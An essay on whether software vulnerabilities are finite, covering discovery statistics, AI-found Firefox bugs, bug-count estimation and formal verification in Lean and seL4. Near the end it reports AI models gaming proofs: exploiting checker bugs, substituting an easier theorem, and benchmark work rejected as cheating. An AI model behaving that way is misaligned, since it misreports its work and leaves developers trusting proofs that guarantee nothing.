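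Eric Rescorla's paper "Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?" first looked at four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline in the rate at which vulnerabilities were found. Rescorla then grouped the vulnerabilities by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the data, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, he got a half-life of about two and a half years. (His fitted curve implies about 2.8 years, and elsewhere he gives three and a half.) He couldn't rule out that the supply of vulnerabilities wasn't shrinking at all.

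Publishing a fix tells attackers about a bug they might never have found, and many users are slow to install the fix. Rescorla concluded that if there are always plenty more bugs, fixing one brings almost no benefit to offset this harm, and the people hunting for vulnerabilities might do more good elsewhere. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, called the abundance of bugs unsurprising. Its rule of thumb was one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of commercial code, or about 10,000 in a program of 30 million lines.

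Rescorla's method is limited because he couldn't measure how hard people were searching. If the remaining bugs become twice as hard to find while twice as many people look for them, the number found each month stays the same. He acknowledged this problem and the poor state of the database, which often listed only recent versions of a program as vulnerable.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, collected better data on one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long given priority to security. They read old versions of its source code to find out when each vulnerability had entered. People reported 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years, and 87 of them were already in the version released at the start of that period, in May 1998.

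Reports of those old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and one of them fitted the data acceptably. It estimated that the rate fell from about one report every 20 days to one every 42 days, and that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42 still to be found.

A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. People found 58 bugs in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, or 48% as many. If the count kept falling at that rate over later periods of the same length, the total would come to about 112, of which people had found 77% by the end of the study. Neither figure is very reliable, because Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how much effort people put into looking for bugs either. Perhaps the count fell because people lost interest in old OpenBSD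 code.

The decline was also slow. Half of the reported old vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to be found, and some took far longer. MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD in 2026. That bug must have been in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but their counts couldn't include it because it hadn't been found yet.

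A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, examined 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs became more secure with age, but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Firefox had almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD.

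By 2020 there was decent evidence that the old vulnerabilities in a well-maintained program become fewer over years rather than months, but little evidence that new ones were becoming rarer.

### How often two people find the same bug

Another clue is how often two people independently find the same vulnerability. If a program has only a few vulnerabilities, this should happen often.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a stockpile of zero-days from 2002 to 2016 for the RAND Corporation. Outsiders had found 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days and 5.7% after a year, according to CyberScoop. After 14 years, they had found 40%. The average exploit stayed useful for 6.9 years.

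Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used ordinary bug reports to measure how often a second person found the same bug. In their first version, which covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, they put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year, as Naked Security reported. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted to two mistakes and revised the rate to 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

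The two teams measured different things. The RAND stockpile contained bugs that somebody had chosen to keep secret, and people probably keep the ones they expect others to miss. Bug reports include many bugs that are easy to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also points out that RAND's data set was small and possibly unusual, and that it recorded when a vulnerability became public. It would therefore have missed cases where a foreign intelligence agency found the same bug and kept it secret.

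Both results suggest that in 2017 each searcher was finding only a small part of the bugs that existed. The total could still have been small, because two people who look in different places won't find the same bugs. The timing of the repeat discoveries suggests that people don't search at random. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of them came in the first month after the original disclosure. Perhaps a new feature or technique leads several researchers to the same code at once.

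### The price of the next bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much more computing power it takes to find more bugs. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and worked out what would have happened with more machines.

Böhme and Falk found that a fuzzer running on twice as many machines could find the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time required far more machines, because each additional bug multiplied the number needed. If each additional bug doubles the number, ten more bugs require 1,024 times as many machines. Böhme and Falk assumed that the machines would cooperate perfectly, so a real fuzzer would need even more.

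This favors a developer who has already searched hard. In one of their examples, Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it stops finding anything, then uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five more critical bugs. After Google fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. In Anderson's model, the number of bugs an attacker finds also grows with the logarithm of his effort.

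The attacker's alternative is to use a different tool. A bug that a fuzzer would need a billion machines to reach may be obvious to a model that reads the code. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each new AI model makes some previously undiscoverable bugs findable and "exposes a new tail behind it". AISLE agrees that the number of security bugs is finite, but thinks that we are nowhere near finding them all. As evidence, it notes that a decade of automated analysis keeps turning up bugs in the same programs, and that the prices brokers pay for exploits are rising. (AISLE is an AI security firm, so it benefits if there is always more to find.)

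But rising prices don't support AISLE's case much. If better tools kept making vulnerabilities easy to find, prices would probably fall. A price of $9 million for a way to break into an iPhone suggests that Apple has made such methods scarce, although growing demand from governments would also raise the price.

MTS argues that the bug in OpenBSD suggests the supply of bugs is finite, though some people took its discovery as a sign that the supply is endless. If it were endless, MTS argues, one would expect Mythos to have found something like a thousand such bugs. A single 27-year-old bug in one of the world's most carefully checked systems is what one would expect if each bug were harder to find than the last. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns only what one model could find. The best way to settle the question is to see what stronger models find in code that earlier models have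 already searched, and Firefox is the best-documented case.

### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla has published how many security bugs it fixed each month up to April 2026. The last row of the table comes from TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), a Brazilian news report about one release.

| Period | Security bugs fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 to 30 a month |
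| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Firefox 159, late October 2026 | 167 in one release |

Of the bugs Mozilla fixed in April, 271 were found with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Outsiders reported another 41 bugs, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. About a third of those 111 were also found with Mythos but fixed in other releases, a third were found with other AI models, and a third were found by methods such as fuzzing.

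Some of these bugs were old, including a 20-year-old one in the code that transforms XML documents. In May, Mozilla wrote that it still hadn't found all the bugs.

By autumn OpenAI's models were also finding bugs in Firefox. TecStudio's article credits them with dozens of the 167 bugs fixed in Firefox 159, though its headline implies they found all of them. On 7 November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that a model trained to find exploitable weaknesses had found 81 bugs, which Mozilla rated high severity. Some of the 81 may be among the 167, so adding the two figures could count some bugs twice.

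Mozilla's autumn figures are easy to misread because it has changed how it publishes them. It used to group memory bugs that its own staff had found under a single entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. Firefox 150 had three such entries, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, so the same release would produce 316 advisories instead of three. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that such counts aren't a reliable measure of security anyway, because companies don't have to publish the bugs they find themselves.

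Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September. Firefox 159 came out about two weeks after Firefox 158, so its 167 fixes cover only about half a month. Two such releases in a month would contain 334 fixes, fewer than in April but more than ten times the monthly rate in 2025.

Firefox therefore still had bugs left to find after at least six months of intensive searching. The supply may still be shrinking, because more people were searching with models in October than in April, and the models were stronger, so they would be expected to find more bugs even if the supply were the same. This is Rescorla's difficulty again, and it will remain until somebody reports how much searching produced each count.

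The advisories give some idea of which bugs were left. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) begins with 20 high-severity bugs and credits nine to Mozilla, six to Amy Burnett of OpenAI and five to other people. Seven of Mozilla's nine were "use-after-free" bugs, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. None of OpenAI's six were, and five were in the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages. The sample is tiny, but the two teams seem to have searched in different places or been good at different things. If so, a second searcher may find many bugs that the first one missed.

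Some bugs did run out, because Mozilla changed Firefox's design. In earlier years, researchers had escaped the browser's sandbox several times by tampering with "prototypes", shared templates from which its trusted code builds objects. Mozilla stopped fixing these escapes one at a time and made the templates unchangeable by default, which removed the whole family of bugs, including any that nobody had found. When Mozilla read the logs of its AI searches in 2026, it saw that the models had repeatedly tried this route and failed.

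### Had Mythos found most of them?

Chauvin estimated that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods such as fuzzing, had probably found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. If he is right, no later model will find as many old vulnerabilities as Mythos did. This prediction can be tested against what later models find.

He had two reasons. Nobody had searched most of this code for vulnerabilities before, so Mythos had an unusually easy start. He also thinks that severe vulnerabilities tend to be simple. An exploit may be very complicated, but the mistake behind it is often plain to anyone looking for mistakes who reads the right lines. He made exceptions for use-after-free bugs, bugs that depend on the exact timing of two operations, and weaknesses in the design of encryption protocols. He called the estimate his best guess and invited others to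 challenge it.

His estimate looks somewhat high for Firefox. If the 180 high-severity bugs that Mythos found for Firefox 150 were 70% to 80% of the total, between 45 and 77 remained. GPT-6 Cyber has since found 81 on its own, and other searchers found more.

But Chauvin was also counting bugs found by other means. If the same proportion of all 423 bugs fixed in April were of high severity, about 281 were, and between 70 and 120 high-severity bugs would have remained. The 81 fall within that range but leave little room for bugs that others found. Some of the 81 may also be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, which Mythos never searched. And Chauvin's figure was an average over many programs. People have searched Firefox for decades, so it had fewer easy bugs to begin with, and Mythos may have found a smaller share of its bugs.

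His other prediction has held up better. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer and more specialised model than Mythos, found fewer than half as many high-severity bugs in Firefox. This is consistent with the old bugs becoming scarcer, but OpenAI may not have searched the whole browser. Nine of the 20 bugs at the top of the Firefox 158 list are use-after-free bugs, which also fits his view of which bugs would be left.

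### Chrome, curl and Linux

The figures for other important programs measure different things, so none of them can be set beside the Firefox series.

When Böhme and Falk wrote in 2020, Google had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome by fuzzing alone, and fuzzing hadn't found every bug. On 30 September 2026, *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported one day's updates to the two browsers. Developers were therefore still finding serious bugs in both after months of AI searching. Google's nightly scans of new code stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities in May, so some of Chrome's bugs are new.

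curl is a small program for transferring data that a vast number of other programs rely on. Its developers test it thoroughly in continuous integration, yet the typical security flaw is more than seven years old when they fix it. daily.dev's *A twenty five years old curl bug* summarises a post about one that lasted nearly 25 years. Many of curl's flaws come from C, a language that leaves memory checks to the programmer, but this one was an error of logic that could have occurred in any language.

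If curl's flaws disappeared at a steady rate and half were gone after seven years, people would be finding about 9% of them a year. This is only a rough guide, since nobody knows the age of the flaws that are still there. But it shows how slow the old methods were even on a small and well-tended program, and how much room AI has to speed things up. (curl has meanwhile closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reports, because of the growing number of AI-generated ones.)

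OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber triggered 1,724 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user greater control of the machine. This is alarming for anyone who hasn't installed the patches, but it doesn't show how many undiscovered vulnerabilities the kernel still has.

Totals for all software are even weaker evidence about any one program. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a social media post claiming that 3% of all the "critical" bugs ever recorded were found in a single month. The post gives no source. Even if the figure is right, much of the surge probably comes from programs that nobody had searched properly before, as Errata Security would predict.

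### Counting frogs in a pond

It would be better to estimate the number of remaining bugs directly, as biologists do with animal populations. To count the frogs in a pond, they catch some, mark them and let them go. Later they catch some more and see how many have marks.

In *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?*, Schneier (2015) drew attention to Geer's proposal to count a program's vulnerabilities by having three or more independent teams test it and comparing what they find.

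Suppose one team finds 200 vulnerabilities in a program and another finds 80, 40 of which the first team also found. The first team found half of the second team's vulnerabilities. If those 80 are typical, the first team found half of all the vulnerabilities, so the total is 400. Together the teams found 240 different ones, which leaves 160 undiscovered. In general, the estimated total is the first team's count times the second's, divided by the number that both found.

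The weak point is the assumption that the 80 are typical. Some bugs are easy for everyone to find, and these increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Suppose a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities, 200 of them easy and 800 hard, and that each search finds 90% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each search finds 220. The two share about 164, nearly all easy, so the estimate is 220 × 220 ÷ 164, or about 295. The developers would think they had found most of the bugs when more than 700 remained.

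Two searches with the same AI model are especially likely to make the estimate too low, because both will miss the bugs that the model can't detect. If the second team instead deliberately looks where the first one didn't, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

One of Schneier's readers pointed out that fixing bugs between searches also invalidates the count. If the developers fix the first 200 before the second search starts, the second team can't find any of them again. It finds 40 bugs instead of 80, and the overlap is zero, so the formula gives no estimate. The record of Firefox fixes can't supply an estimate either, because Mozilla fixed what Mythos found before GPT-6 Cyber produced its 81.

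OpenAI could get around this with a program like Firefox, whose old versions are public. It could run GPT-6 Cyber on the last version before the Mythos fixes and count how many of the 271 bugs it finds. If it finds 250, the two models find much the same bugs, but if it finds 60, there are probably a great many more. A low number would be more informative, because a high one might only mean that both models miss the same bugs.

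Developers who fix every bug they find can estimate the total by repeating the same search and tracking how many new bugs each run finds. If the first run finds 200 and the second finds 100, continued halving suggests a total of 400. This estimate is reliable only if each run involves the same effort, the bugs are about equally hard to find, and nobody adds new code between runs. Real projects seldom meet the last condition.

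Either way, developers learn only about the bugs that their tools could find in principle. Another of Schneier's readers observed that bugs are easy or hard to find only relative to the methods of the day, and that new methods keep arriving. An estimate of zero remaining bugs would mean that this kind of search had nothing left to find. That may be enough for the restricted claim, provided that attackers don't have a better kind of search.

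### Old bugs and new ones

Most of the bugs Mythos found had built up over decades. Once developers clear that backlog, whether bugs run out depends on how many new ones they add.

Suppose a project releases its program in regular cycles. In each cycle, the developers introduce some new vulnerabilities, catch most of them before release, and later find a share of those that got through. The number in the released program settles at

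(new vulnerabilities per cycle × share missed before release) ÷ share found per cycle afterwards.

If a program gains 20 new vulnerabilities per cycle and the checks miss 5% of them, one reaches users each cycle. If the developers then find and fix 20% of the released vulnerabilities each cycle, the number settles at five, because 20% of five is one, the same as the number added.

A large backlog doesn't change how many vulnerabilities eventually remain. If the program starts with 500 old vulnerabilities, about 58 remain after ten cycles and 11 after twenty. During those years the developers report many fixes, and an outsider might conclude that the program is hopeless when it is improving fast. The outsider can tell by checking how old the bugs are. One of Schneier's readers had seen a project that constantly issued security patches, nearly all for code it had just released. Those patches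 would never stop, but the older code might have had almost no bugs left.

Now suppose AI lets the developers write eight times as much code, with the same number of vulnerabilities per line. The number settles at 40 instead of five. To get back to five, they would have to cut the share of vulnerabilities they miss before release from 5% to 0.625%.

Searching harder after release can't do this, because even if the developers found every escaped vulnerability within one cycle, eight new ones would still reach users in every cycle.

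The assumption that eight times as much code brings eight times as many vulnerabilities is only a guess. Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant relationship between the amount of new code in eight versions of OpenBSD and the number of vulnerabilities people found in that code within four years, though with only eight versions they could easily have missed one. The kind of code also seemed to matter. The version that added OpenSSL and other encryption software had the most reported vulnerabilities per line, perhaps because such code attracts more attention from people looking for bugs.

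### Code that AI writes

AI-written code could raise the number of new vulnerabilities in two ways: there may be more of it, and each line may be worse.

Studies from 2025 found that language models often write insecure code. Veracode, which sells code-security tools, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution. The models produced the insecure one 45% of the time. Newer and larger models were better at writing working code but hardly any better at writing secure code. For *BaxBench* (2025), Vero and colleagues had models write 392 small server programs and then attacked them. They exploited about half of the programs that worked correctly.

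Both studies used models that are now far out of date. They also provide little evidence about whether AI is worse than people, because nobody gave human programmers the same tasks, and Veracode picked tasks that are easy to get wrong. The studies do show that a model can write working code that is insecure. A developer who checks only that the program works will miss the security flaws, just as Anna's tests missed her bug.

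In the formula, such mistakes raise the number of new vulnerabilities, but the same AI can lower the share that developers miss. If the number of new vulnerabilities doubles from 100 to 200 while the share missed falls from 5% to 1%, the released program has two instead of five. The share missed falls less if one model both writes and checks the code, because a model that can't recognize a dangerous pattern will write it and then approve it. Checking with a different model should help, as would a fuzzer, which doesn't rely on any model's judgment.

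GitHub counted nearly a billion commits (recorded changes to code) in 2025, about 25% more than the year before. At that pace, the yearly count would grow eightfold in a little over nine years. Commits are a poor measure of the amount of code, because a change can delete lines as well as add them. AI agents have also probably quickened the pace since then.

If this growth happens mainly where security isn't critical, as Buterin expects, it needn't make critical components worse. The developers of a pump controller don't need eight times as much code just because AI could write it, and they can use their productivity gains to search for bugs instead.

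Browsers are a harder case because they are critical and constantly growing. The code Holley warns about, which people can no longer follow, could raise the share of new vulnerabilities that developers miss. If Firefox grew eightfold and its developers also missed twice the share of new vulnerabilities, because they and their tools understood the code less well, the number in the example would settle at 80 instead of 40. Mozilla can prevent this by refusing code that its engineers don't understand, but it would give up some of the speed that AI offers, and competing browser makers may not make the same choice.

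## Proving a small core correct and isolating the rest

Developers who search for bugs never quite know when to stop. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, the verification company Galois asks whether Mozilla, having fixed 423 security bugs in one month, will have to fix 450 more the next. It wants developers to prove critical parts correct instead, such as the code that keeps one program out of another's memory. Galois has a commercial interest in that answer, but a proof can show that no bug of a certain kind remains, which a search can't do. Buterin named proof alongside bug-finding, and either would make premise 1 true.

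### A proof about every caption

Suppose Anna moves the decision about caption length into a function of its own. It receives the number from the picture file and returns how many characters to copy. In Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, it could look like this:

```
def captionLength (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n ≤ 256 then n else 0

theorem never_too_long (n : Nat) : captionLength n ≤ 256 := by
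  unfold captionLength
  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines are the program. It returns the number if that is 256 or less, and otherwise returns 0, so that an overlong caption doesn't appear at all. The line beginning with "theorem" is the specification that, for every natural number *n*, the result is at most 256. The last two lines are the proof, which splits the problem into the program's two cases. Either *n* is at most 256 and the result is *n*, or the result is 0.

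A tester would try 5,000 and perhaps 257. The proof covers every number because it reasons about two cases instead of individual numbers. Proofs about loops also need induction. If a property holds before a loop starts, and each pass preserves it, it holds however many times the loop runs. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* gives the general reason this works, which is that an infinite collection of things can all be built from a few kinds of step, so it is enough to reason about the steps.

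Lean expands the proof into a long chain of elementary steps, and a fairly small program, the kernel, checks each one against fixed logical rules. Anyone can write the proof, including an AI, and Anna doesn't have to trust the AI or even understand the last two lines.

She does have to read the theorem, because a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it too, and then no picture would ever have a caption. So she needs a second property, that the result equals *n* whenever *n* is at most 256. The theorem also covers only natural numbers, which start at zero in Lean. If the browser runs a C version of the function that stores the length as a signed number, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that version. An attacker can write −1 in the file, which passes the check because it is less than 256, and the copying code may then interpret it as an enormous positive number.

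### Why Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never writing outside its own memory. This holds for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose Anna had a tool that always gave the right answer about this property. She could take any program *P* and build a new one that runs *P* inside a safe simulator and then, if *P* ever finishes, deliberately writes where it shouldn't. The new program would make that bad write exactly when *P* finishes, so she could use her tool to find out whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide that for every *P*, so Anna's tool can't exist.

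Rice's theorem rules out a single method that is right about all programs, but people can still know whether a particular program is secure. A tool can return "yes", "no" or "don't know", and developers can choose to write programs for which it returns "yes". Anna wrote the caption function and knows why it is safe, so she can supply the reason as a proof. If she can't prove that a loop is safe, she can replace it. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends.

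The theorem matters more for old code. No tool can promise to certify whatever Firefox's developers happened to write over several decades, even the parts that are in fact correct. (Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could examine every state that a program can reach. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.)

### seL4, CompCert and encryption code

The best-known proof about a real program concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the rest. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, completed the proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for every line of code. It showed that this code always follows its specification, so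 the code never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

Trying to prove the kernel correct turned out to be a good way to find bugs. According to slides by NICTA (2009), testing had found 16, and verification then found 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification, which states what the kernel should do. About a third of the bugs that verification found were therefore in the specification. The testing took only about two months, so these figures aren't a fair comparison between verification and modern fuzzing.

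The project took about 25 person-years, including ten spent on general tools and methods. The team estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would take six, compared with four to six for ordinary careful engineering without a proof. At six person-years per 7,500 lines, a program of 10 million lines would take 8,000 person-years even if effort grew only in proportion to the code, which made proving a browser correct impractical before AI.

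CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the instructions it produces do what the C program says. Xavier Leroy, who led the work, wrote in 2009 that it had taken 42,000 lines and about three person-years. Researchers at the University of Utah soon wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, and used it to compare compilers. They found more than 325 bugs in the compilers they tested, which included the two that most developers used. In CompCert, they found a few mistakes in parts that the proof didn't cover. After those were fixed, according to seL4's page on its own proofs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no case in which CompCert produced wrong code. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages, the stages that CompCert's proof covers.

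Verified encryption code came next. Firefox has used parts of HACL\*, a verified library, since 2017, and Chrome uses verified arithmetic from Fiat Cryptography. The first version of HACL\* had about 800 lines of specifications for about 7,000 lines of C. Encryption code is close to ideal for verification because the encryption standards already define exactly what it must compute, while fast implementations are long and easy to get wrong.

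### What AI has done to the cost

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that verification would become mainstream. He reasoned that hallucination, AI's best-known weakness, does little harm here, because if a model invents a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

Within months, a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean, run its tests and proved properties of the Lean version for every possible input. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, remarks in *Lean* that people hadn't expected this to be possible yet. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the part of the smart-contract language Move that checks how programs share data. According to Lean's June 2026 slides, the work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey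 still had to supply the new ideas for the harder proofs.

Benchmarks show the same trend. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore the proof hints removed from a program. The best result rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for the strongest single model in a later test, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). On seL4 itself, a model small enough to run on a local machine proved 341 of 660 theorems in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). People had already stated those theorems and proved the facts they depend on, so the task was much easier than verifying a new kernel.

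The largest jump was on VeriContest, a set of 1,007 programming-competition problems in the language Rust. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved the given code correct on its first attempt for 13.95% of the problems. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for the full set of problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole set cost $1,792.

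Those two results aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 had one try in the benchmark's own proof language, whereas Opus 5.5 worked in Lean, with up to three hours and 40 official checks per theorem. (Serbanuta and colleagues also work for the company that makes the tool.) But most of the improvement seems to come from the models. When the team tested Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's original protocol on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it failed on only one.

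Unlike short competition problems, real software has many interlocking parts. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents fixed specifications for 43 real projects and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects in the 90 minutes allowed. The specifications it failed to prove tended to depend on the same few facts about the whole project, which it never discovered. Ye and colleagues count a project only if every specification is proved, because any unproved one may leave a bug undetected. Today's models would probably complete more projects, given how quickly models mastered VeriContest.

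Attempting verification can also be worthwhile even when it fails. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, tried it on C++ code already in use. Leading models often missed bugs when asked to review the code but found them when asked to prove it correct, according to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). This is probably because a proof can't be finished without dealing with the awkward cases that a reviewer can skim past. This is one company's experience, reported without figures, but it agrees with what happened at seL4.

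### What mathematics can and can't show

AI now writes proofs far larger than seL4's. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* put Anthropic's Lean version of that theorem at 13 million lines. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude and released in November, ran to 17 million lines, and the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. At seL4's ratio of 27 lines of proof per line of code, 17 million lines would cover a program of about 630,000 lines, though the comparison is very rough. Within days the same proof had a version of only 76,000 lines, according to Michael Rubinstein, who checked it, so line count is a poor measure of how much reasoning a proof contains.

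More importantly, mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis says, and it fits in a sentence, so anyone can compare the Lean statement with the textbooks. Nobody has such a short, agreed statement of what a browser should do. A theorem also stays proved, whereas Firefox changes every day and each change can break a proof that depended on the old code. And unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a browser has to run on a machine that an attacker can reach.

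Developers can sometimes make code easier to prove correct by simplifying it. In five cases in *Vero*, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original algorithms. The new code was slower.

### How verified software still fails

A proof applies to a particular property of particular code, running on a machine that behaves as the proof assumes. In practice, the choice of property, the choice of code and the assumptions about the machine have each led to failures.

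A verifier can accept a faulty program if the specification is too weak. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result isn't negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the function returns 0, and the verifier accepts it. They also reproduced an earlier team's method for generating verified programs. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those included no statement of what the result should be. Their own system requires such a statement, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

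In 1979, Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a proof that anyone who could decrypt messages could also factor a certain large number, which people believed to be very hard. Buterin (2026) recalls in *A shallow dive into formal verification* that Ron Rivest soon noticed an attacker could factor the number by tricking the key's owner into decrypting messages the attacker had chosen. The proof was correct, but it also showed how to carry out this attack. Rabin had left out the property that mattered, that the scheme should stay secure even if the attacker sees some decrypted messages.

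In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda found that a version of libcrux, a partly verified encryption library, produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different computers. The mistake was in a fallback routine for processors that lack a certain instruction, and nobody had completed the proofs for that part of the library. Buterin cites this as an example of a common pattern in which developers verify part of a program and the rest turns out to have worse bugs than they expected.

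The Lean version of zlib failed in a similar way. Somebody used an AI agent to attack it over a weekend with fuzzers and other tools. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) relays that after 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the Lean program itself. It did find a way to make the program stop working, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The proofs covered neither problem.

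The main theorem about that program also covers less than it seems to. It guarantees that if you compress less than a gigabyte of data and decompress the result, you get the original data back. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this. The theorem applies only to files that the program compressed itself, but an attacker would send one he had made by hand, just as he would to Anna's library.

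A proof about source code is worth little if the compiler changes what the code means. CompCert is a compiler designed to prevent this, but the Csmith researchers found that it had produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, a number too large for the instruction's signed 16-bit field. CompCert's description of the processor omitted the limit because its developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would catch an oversized number.

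One remedy is to prove properties of the final machine code, as researchers later did for seL4 on some processors. AI may also make it possible to do without the compiler. In *evm-smith*, an AI wrote a small smart contract directly as 86 bytes of low-level code, along with a proof that the contract always holds enough money to pay its users back. Buterin likes this approach because people can read a simple, slow version of a program while their machines run a fast one, with a proof that both always give the same results.

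Correct software can still be attacked through the hardware it runs on. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program read the operating-system kernel's memory. Even a kernel with no bugs would have been exposed. Buterin gives the example of an attacker a few metres away who works out an encryption key from fluctuations in a device's electrical signals. Proofs of security against such attacks exist, but each assumes something about what the attacker can measure. Some assume that he sees the values inside a circuit but overlook that he may also see how they change.

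On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what Lean accepted as a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The proof, made with AI assistance, exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof that false is true, which makes it possible to prove anything. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to an account by Leonardo de Moura quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026) describe another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. In September Trail of Bits found another way to make Lean display a false proof as correct.

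A proof written honestly is very unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. But an AI trying hard to finish a proof may exploit one on purpose, or cheat in a simpler way. Buterin caught a model replacing the statement he had given it with an easier one. Of the specifications that the best agent in *Vero* failed to prove, 14% failed because the graders rejected its work as cheating. A second checker with different code helps. One such checker, nanoda, didn't have the bug that Kumar used, but according to the notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), he wrote an invalid proof that both checkers accepted by also exploiting an unrelated bug in nanoda.

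Flaws in the proof checker are probably the least serious of these problems, though they get the most attention. Checkers are small, thousands of people rely on them, and developers automatically recheck every old proof after a fix. Mistakes in the property being proved are the hardest to correct, because no tool can report a requirement that somebody forgot to include.

### Saying what people want

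The first of Buterin's two exceptions from 2025 was that some flaws will remain because human intentions are complicated. He set it aside in a sentence then, but gives it much more weight in his 2026 essay. He argues that people call software correct if it does what they want, but nobody can write down everything they want, or even fully know it. So a proof can only compare a program with something else the person wrote, not with the person's intentions.

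He thinks this is still useful because people can write down what they want in several ways, such as examples in a test or a general rule in a proof, and have a computer check that these agree. Ten friends could each list the properties they think a program should have. If a property fails, either the program or the friend who listed it is wrong, and either mistake is worth finding.

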